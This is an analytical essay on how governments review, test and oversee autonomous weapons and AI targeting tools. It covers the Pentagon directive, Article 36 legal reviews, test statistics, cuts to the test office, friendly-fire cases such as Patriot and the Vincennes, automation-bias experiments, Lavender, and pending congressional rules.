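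Even an unused review may affect how weapons are designed, because engineers may keep a person in charge of choosing targets to avoid the review. Secrecy makes this impossible to check. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the dangers of these weapons.

The rules may be changing. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It also requires a yearly review of the directive and adds a classified annex on sensitive matters. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. Horowitz told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego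 was more worried and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was considering.

The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. A defence official was wrong to tell NOTUS that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop".

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the legal review. Any member state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal, expected use rather than every possible misuse. They ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can direct it at a military target or limit its effects.

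A lawyer can answer these questions about a rifle without knowing much about who will fire it, because the soldier decides what to shoot. With the truck-hunting drone, software helps tell military trucks from civilian ones, so the lawyer needs to know how often and where it misidentifies them. After a good review, the lawyer might conclude that the drone is lawful on desert roads but unlawful in towns. The army would then have to turn that finding into instructions for commanders.

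More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia and China, but the United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not. Joining does not guarantee that a state conducts reviews, and the United States requires them under its own policy even though it has not joined. Researchers have generally found evidence of regular reviews in only about 20 countries, although others may review weapons without saying so, since Article 36 does not require states to publish the results. A country also has to review the drones it imports, which may be difficult if the manufacturer will not share its software or test data.

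Article 36 suits weapons that stay the same after approval, but engineers may retrain the drone's software every few weeks as the enemy repaints its trucks or hides them under nets. It is unclear when an updated drone becomes a new weapon that needs another review. Under the American directive, a modified weapon needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The services must also legally review a weapon when they modify it.

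Small updates can add up to a substantial change. Suppose the approved drone misidentifies 1% of civilian trucks, and each update raises that error rate by 15%, to 1.15% after the first. These increases would compound to a rate of about 4% after ten updates. A reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one might never object, but a comparison with the version officials originally approved would reveal the increase.

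The directive makes the problem more pressing because it requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI. This is a sensible safety measure, since an army needs to correct faults quickly. But every correction makes the earlier test results a less reliable guide to how the weapon will behave. The services must therefore test changes made after the main operational trials, using automated tools and simulation where they can, to ensure that the changes have not weakened critical safety features.

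### The British approach

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) sets out how the Ministry of Defence should make its AI dependable. According to The Cove, the standard in the November 2024 version is "appropriate human oversight". This wording is about as flexible as the American phrase.

The two sets of rules differ mainly in scope. JSP 936 applies to AI throughout British defence, including software that only recommends targets, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. A British counterpart of Lavender would therefore have to meet rules on dependable AI. The American directive, however, also covers autonomous weapons that use no AI.

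Britain's JSP 936 also relies on assessing risks throughout a system's life, with named senior people responsible for them, whereas the American process concentrates authority in two decisions by very senior officials. The British method should cope better with software that changes every month, but the American one makes it clearer who approved a particular weapon. A government could use both. Britain must also review the legality of new weapons because it is a party to Additional Protocol I.

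### What testers do

Verification checks whether engineers built what the specification describes, and validation checks whether a system built to that specification does the job. Suppose the drone's specification requires it to recognise six-wheeled trucks with canvas covers as targets. If it does so perfectly, it passes verification. But if farmers in the region drive old army trucks with canvas covers, it fails validation, because following the specification will lead it to attack the farmers' trucks.

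Engineers run developmental tests to find and fix faults while they are still designing the weapon. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use it in conditions as close to war as possible, preferably against people who are trying to defeat it. The directive requires both kinds of test for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the military acquires it. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", such as interference between two functions that work properly on their own.

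Engineers can prove mathematically that the software has some properties, for example that it never releases a weapon when the drone's reported position is outside a set boundary. This proof is useful only if the reported position is correct, which it may not be if an enemy is broadcasting false satellite signals. Nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of what a military truck looks like, so engineers have to use trials to test whether the drone recognises one.

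### What 3,000 clean trials would show

Suppose testers show the drone a series of civilian trucks and it correctly ignores every one. They have seen no failures, but that does not mean the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Testers can then work out how high *p* could be before such a clean run became surprising by setting the expression equal to 5% and solving for *p*. This gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is about 10% after 30 clean trials and about 1% after 300. To show that the drone misidentifies fewer than 1 civilian truck in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean trials, which would take five months at 20 trials a day.

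A single failure would raise the total number of trials needed to support the same claim to about 4,700. If testers fixed the fault, they would have new software and, strictly speaking, would have to start counting again.

The trials need not be expensive, because the drone does not have to carry explosives and testers can run its software on recorded video. But the recordings must be different enough to count as separate trials. If the software's mistakes depend mainly on the model of truck, 3,000 pictures of the same 30 trucks provide little more evidence than 30 trials.

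Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. If an army's drones passed 50,000 civilian trucks during a war, they could misidentify about 50 of them, and no one can tell from the test result whether that is acceptable.

### Conditions nobody tested

The calculation applies only if the trials resemble the conditions in which the army will use the drone. Suppose the drone misidentifies 1 civilian truck in 2,000 in trials held entirely in dry, open country. The army then sends it to a region where a tenth of the trucks it meets are on snowy roads, and it misidentifies 1 in 20 of those. Its overall failure rate will be about 1 in 180, more than five times the limit that the trials seemed to establish.

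Testing every combination of conditions separately soon becomes impractical. Four kinds of terrain, five kinds of weather, and day and night make 40 combinations. At 3,000 failure-free trials for each, the drone would need 120,000. Testers can run fewer if they have evidence that some differences, such as light rain, don't affect the drone's performance. Approving the drone only for conditions in which it has done well also requires fewer trials, but this works only if the drone or its user can tell when conditions change.

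The statistics are calculated as if failures were accidents that occur at a steady rate, but an enemy looks for whatever makes the weapon fail and then does it repeatedly. If soldiers discover that a certain pattern of netting hides their trucks from the drone, the drone's success rate could fall from 90% to almost nothing in a week. Civilians may also suffer, because an army that moves its supplies in ordinary lorries gives its opponent a reason to retrain the drone to attack ordinary lorries.

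Armed forces can have a team act as the enemy and try to fool the weapon. Any weakness the team finds is useful, but if it finds none in a month, testers cannot convert that into a failure rate, because a more determined or inventive enemy may do better. The directive's demand that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries" is therefore a good instruction to testers, but no number of trials can show that a weapon has met it.

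Weapons also affect one another. One drone might destroy a truck, and a second drone that looks for hot engines might then mistake a burning car nearby for another target, even if both drones had passed their own tests. Drones that share information can also spread mistakes, because one may treat another's wrong identification as confirmation. An army with 20 types of automated weapon has 190 possible pairs to test and 1,140 groups of three. It can test them alongside the enemy's weapons only if it has captured some.

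Testing is still useful because a run of trials without failures is good evidence of how a weapon performs in the conditions tested, and a failure proves that it can fail. But approval should be provisional. In principle it already is under the directive, which requires the services to monitor a weapon after fielding and work out when changes in its design or surroundings call for more tests.

### The Pentagon's test office

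Somebody other than the buyer should check the tests, because a service that has spent years on a weapon wants it to pass. In the United States, this is the job of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The director approves operational test plans for major programmes and others the office oversees. For autonomous weapons, the directive also makes the office responsible for developing test standards and deciding what further testing a changed weapon needs.

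In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, lists 89 civilian posts across the office's divisions before the order and 30 the month after. The number had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare group, which might well oversee an army's truck-hunting drone, fell from 19 posts to 4, then rose only to 5.

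In an August 2026 letter, a group of lawmakers who oppose the cuts cited the same audit but gave a higher starting figure of 126 posts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The breakdown by division may omit some posts. In both counts, 30 posts remained in June 2025. The lawmakers also said the office's budget had been cut by almost 80%.

The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025, but GAO found that the remaining staff still had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The reorganisation also ended support from the outside analysts who managed the Pentagon's test data, and staff could not access the data for about two months. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but it warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding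 weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

GAO examined weapons in general, but its most relevant finding for autonomous drones is about the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route that lets programmes skip some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the Pentagon's testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff feared that the services might use fast-track routes to avoid operational testing. Cheap drones that armies want quickly would suit such routes. A service would still have to test them under Directive 3000.09, but for most fast-track programmes no independent office would check how well it had done so.

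The public also knows less than before. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the lawmakers' letter. In those reports, the office had told Congress, soldiers and taxpayers which weapons were not working. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports, while a Senate bill would give the office more work on autonomous weapons.

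### Are the reviews too slow?

Hegseth defended the cuts by saying that the test office did redundant work and held back "our ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force made a similar argument, saying it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. CSIS says that Russia learns from every fight in which it uses autonomous weapons, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture."

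Delay does have a cost, especially for drones that may soon be out of date, and some reviews probably are redundant.

But the senior review probably didn't cause much of the delay. The Pentagon says that no weapon had gone through it in the directive's first seven years. Most counter-drone guns that protect bases would not need the review anyway if an operator supervises them, because they defend people by shooting at objects. If approvals for those guns take too long, another part of the buying process is the cause.

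Cutting the number of testers may not save time either, because fewer people take longer to do the same work unless they do it less thoroughly. In December 2025, GAO suggested a better approach, which is to involve testers early. It found that the Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely failed to reflect this and other good practices. A tester who sees the truck-hunting drone at the design stage can point out that farmers drive similar trucks. If nobody notices until the final trials, the Army has to choose between a long delay and fielding a dangerous weapon. According to the lawmakers, the Pentagon had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

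Despite its impatience, CSIS also recommends that American forces test autonomous systems systematically in their own training and exercises, and study where the systems fail before giving them more autonomy. The June memorandum likewise calls for rigorous testing and a national AI test range, although the range is subject to funding.

An army at war can collect evidence quickly by running new software in the background on drones that people are still flying. The software records which trucks it would have attacked, and analysts compare its choices with what the pilots saw. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS. If the software ran on 100,000 flights a month and 1 in 100 recorded a different civilian truck, analysts would have 3,000 trials in three months. The trials would cover wartime roads and weather, and an enemy trying to deceive the drone, without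 the software endangering anyone.

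## Do human overseers catch the machine's mistakes?

Testing cannot remove every fault from a weapon, so armed forces count on people to catch the rest. People catch some mistakes, but in the best-documented failures, trained crews either accepted a wrong reading from the machine or misread a correct one, with only minutes or seconds to decide. Experiments suggest that future officers resist bad advice from AI better than civilians do, but the participants were identifying pictures of aircraft on a screen, with nobody's life at stake.

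### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's approval to fire, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto a shot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

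Several things had gone wrong before the battery's crew looked at the screen. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that a Tornado descending to land matched it. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

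The crew could have waited, and the British inquiry found that the Tornado would probably then have lost its "missile" label as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry reported that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. Even a minute was not long to investigate an unknown aircraft through a radio relay with another battery. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

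Commanders then put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. The second shootdown happened with this safeguard in place. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor searched for the missile, found none, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

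More people would not necessarily have caught the mistake. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

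Patriot's record also shows why it is hard to know when to distrust a machine that is usually right. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of fighting, and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Those two were among only 11 targets that American Patriot units fired at, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. When real attacks are this rare, a crew has to be much more sceptical of each alarm than the system's overall accuracy suggests.

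The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, doubted this would be enough. He quotes a general's description of the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching a screen for hours and then suddenly working out what is happening. Hawley concluded that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

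Hawley had warned the army about automatic operation in a 1992 paper, and trials before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The operators' training did not include this information. After the war, the army added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system, but friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still common in a 2006 trial of new software. In 2017 Hawley reported that they still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

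### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and collected accurate information.

The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines and the military shared. An operator checking its identity signal had pointed his equipment at the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner unless he moved the setting by hand. He picked up a military signal, probably from another aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that this aircraft was on the ground. It adds that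 a sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and the schedule involved two time zones.

The crew then misread the airliner's altitude. It was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but they concluded that it was descending at a fighter's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The first report that it was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. He had less than five minutes to deal with the aircraft, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning so sharply that it tilted.

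It is uncertain how much these errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was heading for his ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe was judging officers of his own military, and he put most of the blame on Iran. But he also wanted the navy to consider adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the ship's large display, so he evidently thought the crew could have used more help.

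*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The official investigation contradicts this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people had to judge that themselves. The crew misunderstood the information Aegis gave them rather than overruling it.

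The case gives some support to Arkin's idea that a machine without fear might behave better than a frightened crew. But an automatic Aegis would have faced the same unidentified aircraft, and the Tornado case shows the danger of software that treats a missing reply as evidence of an enemy. Ships and batteries need reliable ways to recognise friends and civilians, whether a person or a machine makes the final decision.

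### An experiment with 9,000 people

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may act on bad advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, rejecting correct output, is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people responded to advice, using a sample of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the wings and tail of each pictured aircraft to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had five practice pictures, then ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received an opinion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The opinion was right or wrong at random.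 The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in training.

Participants who could change their answer did so 23% of the time. After advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of beginner's overconfidence, in which people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can judge when to rely on it.

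This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the sample size suggests. The figures measure how often people changed their answers, whether or not they were right to do so. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, so it was often reasonable for them to consider another opinion. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable group is uncertain.

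### Do soldiers do better?

Kahn and her colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

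When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, do not overlap. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions said the adviser had been tested extensively, while this description made almost no difference to the civilians.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that military training made the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The estimates adjust for this and for knowledge of AI, but people who choose a military academy may differ from other students in ways the survey did not measure. The civilians also took part three years earlier, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

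Kahn and colleagues probably overstate how often people rejected correct AI advice. They report a rate of about 45% of rounds in both groups, which would be a serious problem, but this seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. They counted 1,592 civilian rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which civilians should have received AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9, or 1,560).

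The experiment may also make overseers look better than they are in practice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer working through a list of recommended targets sees the machine's answer first and has to find a reason to disagree. The experiment also could not test the other form of automation bias, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it. And a cadet who looks at ten pictures in 12 minutes is under less strain than a tired officer who has been approving strikes all night.

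### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claims about human review in a recent war concern Lavender, a system Israel used to help identify suspected militants. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, based on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. They said the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system about 90% accurate, and then approved its widespread use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and that the main check was whether the person was a man. The officers are anonymous, and no outside body has confirmed the accuracy figure or the 20-second reviews.

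The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the problem would lie with the commanders rather than the reviewers. If a commander decides that a 90% chance is good enough, an analyst who approves a name at that level is following policy rather than showing automation bias, and better training for the analyst would change very little.

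The two accounts are partly compatible. An army can require an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it during a busy week. The army has not published records of how long each review took, what the analyst looked at or how many names analysts rejected. Those records would settle much of the dispute.

If the officers' account is accurate, the content of the check is more worrying than its length. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake. Even an hour spent on that check would not reveal that the software had wrongly marked a man because he had the same name as a fighter or had been given a fighter's old phone.

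### Iran, 2026

In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take, according to Kahn and colleagues. They also report that before 2026 an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people, whereas the 2003 cell had more than 2,000.

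Neither finding shows whether people caught the system's mistakes. The Pentagon's sworn statement gives a rate of one target every three minutes, but each review could have taken longer if several teams worked at once. For example, if 20 teams had shared 2,000 targets over 96 hours, each team would have had nearly an hour per target. Planners may also have checked many of the targets before the war began. To judge the oversight, investigators would need to know how many recommendations officers rejected and how many of the approved ones were wrong.

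The reduction in staff may matter as much as the speed. Many of those 2,000 people were presumably doing work that software now does faster. But some would have known a particular district or noticed that a report was old, and 20 people cannot know as much between them. It is unclear whether the software makes up for this.

### What a weak review achieves

Suppose, for illustration, that software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer spends 20 seconds on each one, catches 30% of the wrong ones and approves everything else. The review takes about five and a half hours, and 70 of the 970 approved targets are still wrong. The share of wrong targets has fallen only from 10% to about 7%.

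A second reviewer who also catches 30% would reduce the 70 to 49, but only if the two reviewers tend to miss different things. If both rely on the same blurred image, the second may catch almost nothing more. This is roughly what happened with the F/A-18, when operators in three places agreed on the same mistake.

Reviewing about 1,000 targets for five minutes each would take 83 hours, a full working day for ten people. That may be justified when each mistake could kill a family, but the extra time helps only if the reviewers have more information to examine.

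Better software would help too, though perhaps by less than its makers expect. If the software made 50 mistakes instead of 100 and the reviewer still caught 30%, 35 would remain instead of 70. But people find rare mistakes harder to spot. In a simulated baggage search run by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues in 2005, volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If the reviewer's catch rate fell to 10%, 45 wrong targets would remain. That is still fewer than 70, so worries about complacency are not a good reason to keep worse software.

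A weak review can also do harm if it reassures everybody else. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Commanders who believe that an officer has checked the list may not ask for better evidence, though they might if they knew that nobody was checking it.

### Training

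The case for training rests mainly on the cadets' results and on Patriot. The cadets did well, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point, so their training may not explain their results. Patriot is clearer evidence that bad training does harm, since the army had taught its crews to trust the system and had drilled them in routines instead of in recognising false alarms.

Hawley recommends long, practical training with difficult cases, so that operators learn through experience when the system is reliable. He also thinks the army should keep Patriot operators in the job longer, because it moves many of them on before they become experts. This advice fits what went wrong in 2003, but the army has not given it a fair test. In the 2006 trial, for example, the unit's training had gone badly beforehand, so the errors that followed are weak evidence of what good training could achieve.

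If Horowitz and Kahn are right that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI more, a short introductory course might make officers trust it more. An army could test this cheaply by giving the course to a random half of a class and comparing how the two halves respond to wrong advice from an AI system.

### Independent evidence and clearer displays

The best-supported measure is to make people check a machine's recommendation against a separate source. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically and verify the output independently. The review covered work with AI in general, so the size of the benefit in targeting is unknown. The Tornado case also supports this measure, since the British inquiry thought that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise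 the aircraft as friendly.

The evidence has to be independent, even when it comes from people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and machine-gunners had probably seen the same people, and the intercepts had led everyone to expect the enemy. Ramos wants a person to make the decision, but he thinks software might have noticed the contradictions, so it could also be a check on people.

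The evidence on displays is mixed. The Vincennes crew might have avoided one error if the screen had shown the word "ascending", and the cadets made good use of a simple statement about how well the adviser had been tested. But according to Romeo and Conti's review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Many engineers would also like the display to show how uncertain the software is about each target. Neither of the aircraft experiments tested this. A score of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten of the targets with that score are correct, and the scores may become inaccurate when the enemy changes tactics. They could also encourage officers to approve every target above a certain score without looking further, which would amount to the kind of policy that Kahn and colleagues describe in Gaza.

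An army has to plan a system's displays and data early. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service, and that the government should certify systems before it awards a contract. Some conditions can still change later, as when the US Army changed Patriot's procedures after 2003. But an operator cannot check a recommendation against the original images if the designers left no way to open them.

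### Workload limits and planted mistakes

Workload limits would probably help, but there is little evidence about where to set them. Hawley says it is unrealistic to expect people to stay alert for long periods when almost nothing happens. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. A commander could not use either finding to decide whether an officer should review 20 targets in a shift or 200. An army could set a provisional limit and lower it if reviewers began to miss more mistakes.

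Sometimes people should leave more to the machine. Kahn notes that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the controls of an F/A-18 during a catapult launch, because the computer handles the launch more safely. The same may be true of a ship's missile-defence gun. Commanders can also require too much human control. After the second shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but Hawley points out that waiting for permission would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile, though luckily no more arrived.

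Planting mistakes for officers to catch may be the most useful measure armies could add. Airports already insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep staff alert and see who notices. An army could do the same by giving officers target lists that include some targets it knows are wrong. This would make mistakes less rare, and Wolfe's results suggest that people would then be more likely to spot them. I know of no published trial of this with officers who approve real strikes, so the evidence is indirect.

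Planting mistakes would also measure how well the review works. If officers caught 30 of 100 planted mistakes, their true catch rate would probably be between about 21% and 40%. A commander could see whether a new display or a longer review had raised that rate. The planted mistakes would have to resemble real ones, because officers who learned to recognise the fakes would score well and still miss real mistakes. The software would also have to block any strike on a planted target, even if every officer approved it.

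## Who can make a government keep its own rules?

A defence ministry can change, waive or reinterpret its own rules, so a rule is better protected if somebody outside the ministry can enforce it. Legislatures have the most power to enforce rules, but detailed American rules on autonomous weapons had not become law in early December 2026. Companies can refuse to supply the technology, though a government can punish them or buy from someone else. Investigators and courts usually act only after people have died, and they rarely punish anyone for an honest mistake.

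### Why a ministry's own policy is a weak guarantee

Directive 3000.09 binds officers under the US defense secretary much more tightly than it binds the secretary. A colonel who fields an unapproved weapon is disobeying an order, but the secretary can rewrite the order, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in June 2026 without needing a vote in Congress.

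Officials can also change what a rule does without changing its words. They might class a borderline drone as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from senior approval. Or they can remove the people who check that the rule is followed, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did when he cut the Pentagon's test office.

Leaders are most likely to loosen rules when they think delay is the greater danger. According to *The NDAA*, an analysis of recent defence bills (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that an AI system does not quite do what its users intend.

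Congress has responded mainly by requiring the Pentagon to provide information. Basumallik and colleagues describe three requirements, each from a different year's defence bill. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. It must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. It must also notify the committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, naming the weapon and giving the waiver's reason and expected duration.

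These duties make it harder to drop a safeguard secretly, but they don't let Congress stop the Pentagon from dropping one. The Pentagon also doesn't have to send a new notice if it extends a waiver past its expected end date, so a "temporary" waiver could last for years with little scrutiny.

Another recent law requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028. The law defines a system as "major" if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting tool that 20 analysts use could fall outside the requirement, however many strikes it influences.

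### The rules a Senate committee approved

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much stronger set of rules in its National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Congress passes such a bill every year, so members often attach measures to it that might not pass alone.

The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules, which largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill puts the middle position described earlier into legislation. In their one-page summary of it, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) warn that the United States could lose a decisive advantage to China and Russia if it moves slowly, and add that "speed must be matched with care."

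The committee's text therefore urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard already in the directive. Critics have long complained that nobody has defined this phrase. The text goes some way towards defining it, according to Liang, by requiring that:

- people can supervise a system, and intervene or end its use of force
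- a fail-safe lets them take manual control
- the people in charge receive enough data to monitor it
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- it operates in line with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

It would also write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer abolish it alone. The test office, now smaller, would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

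A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than disasters. If a drone picked out 20 civilian trucks as targets and its operators stopped 18 of the attacks, a record of wrongful strikes alone would miss 18 of the 20 errors.

Liang reports that the text would also stop the Pentagon from letting AI or an autonomous system decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would still let AI help choose targets for nuclear weapons. So a president could make the final decision from options that software had largely shaped.

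Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States, or to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The headline is misleading if it suggests a ban on autonomous weapons, because the directive already requires appropriate human judgement and still allows weapons that choose their own targets.

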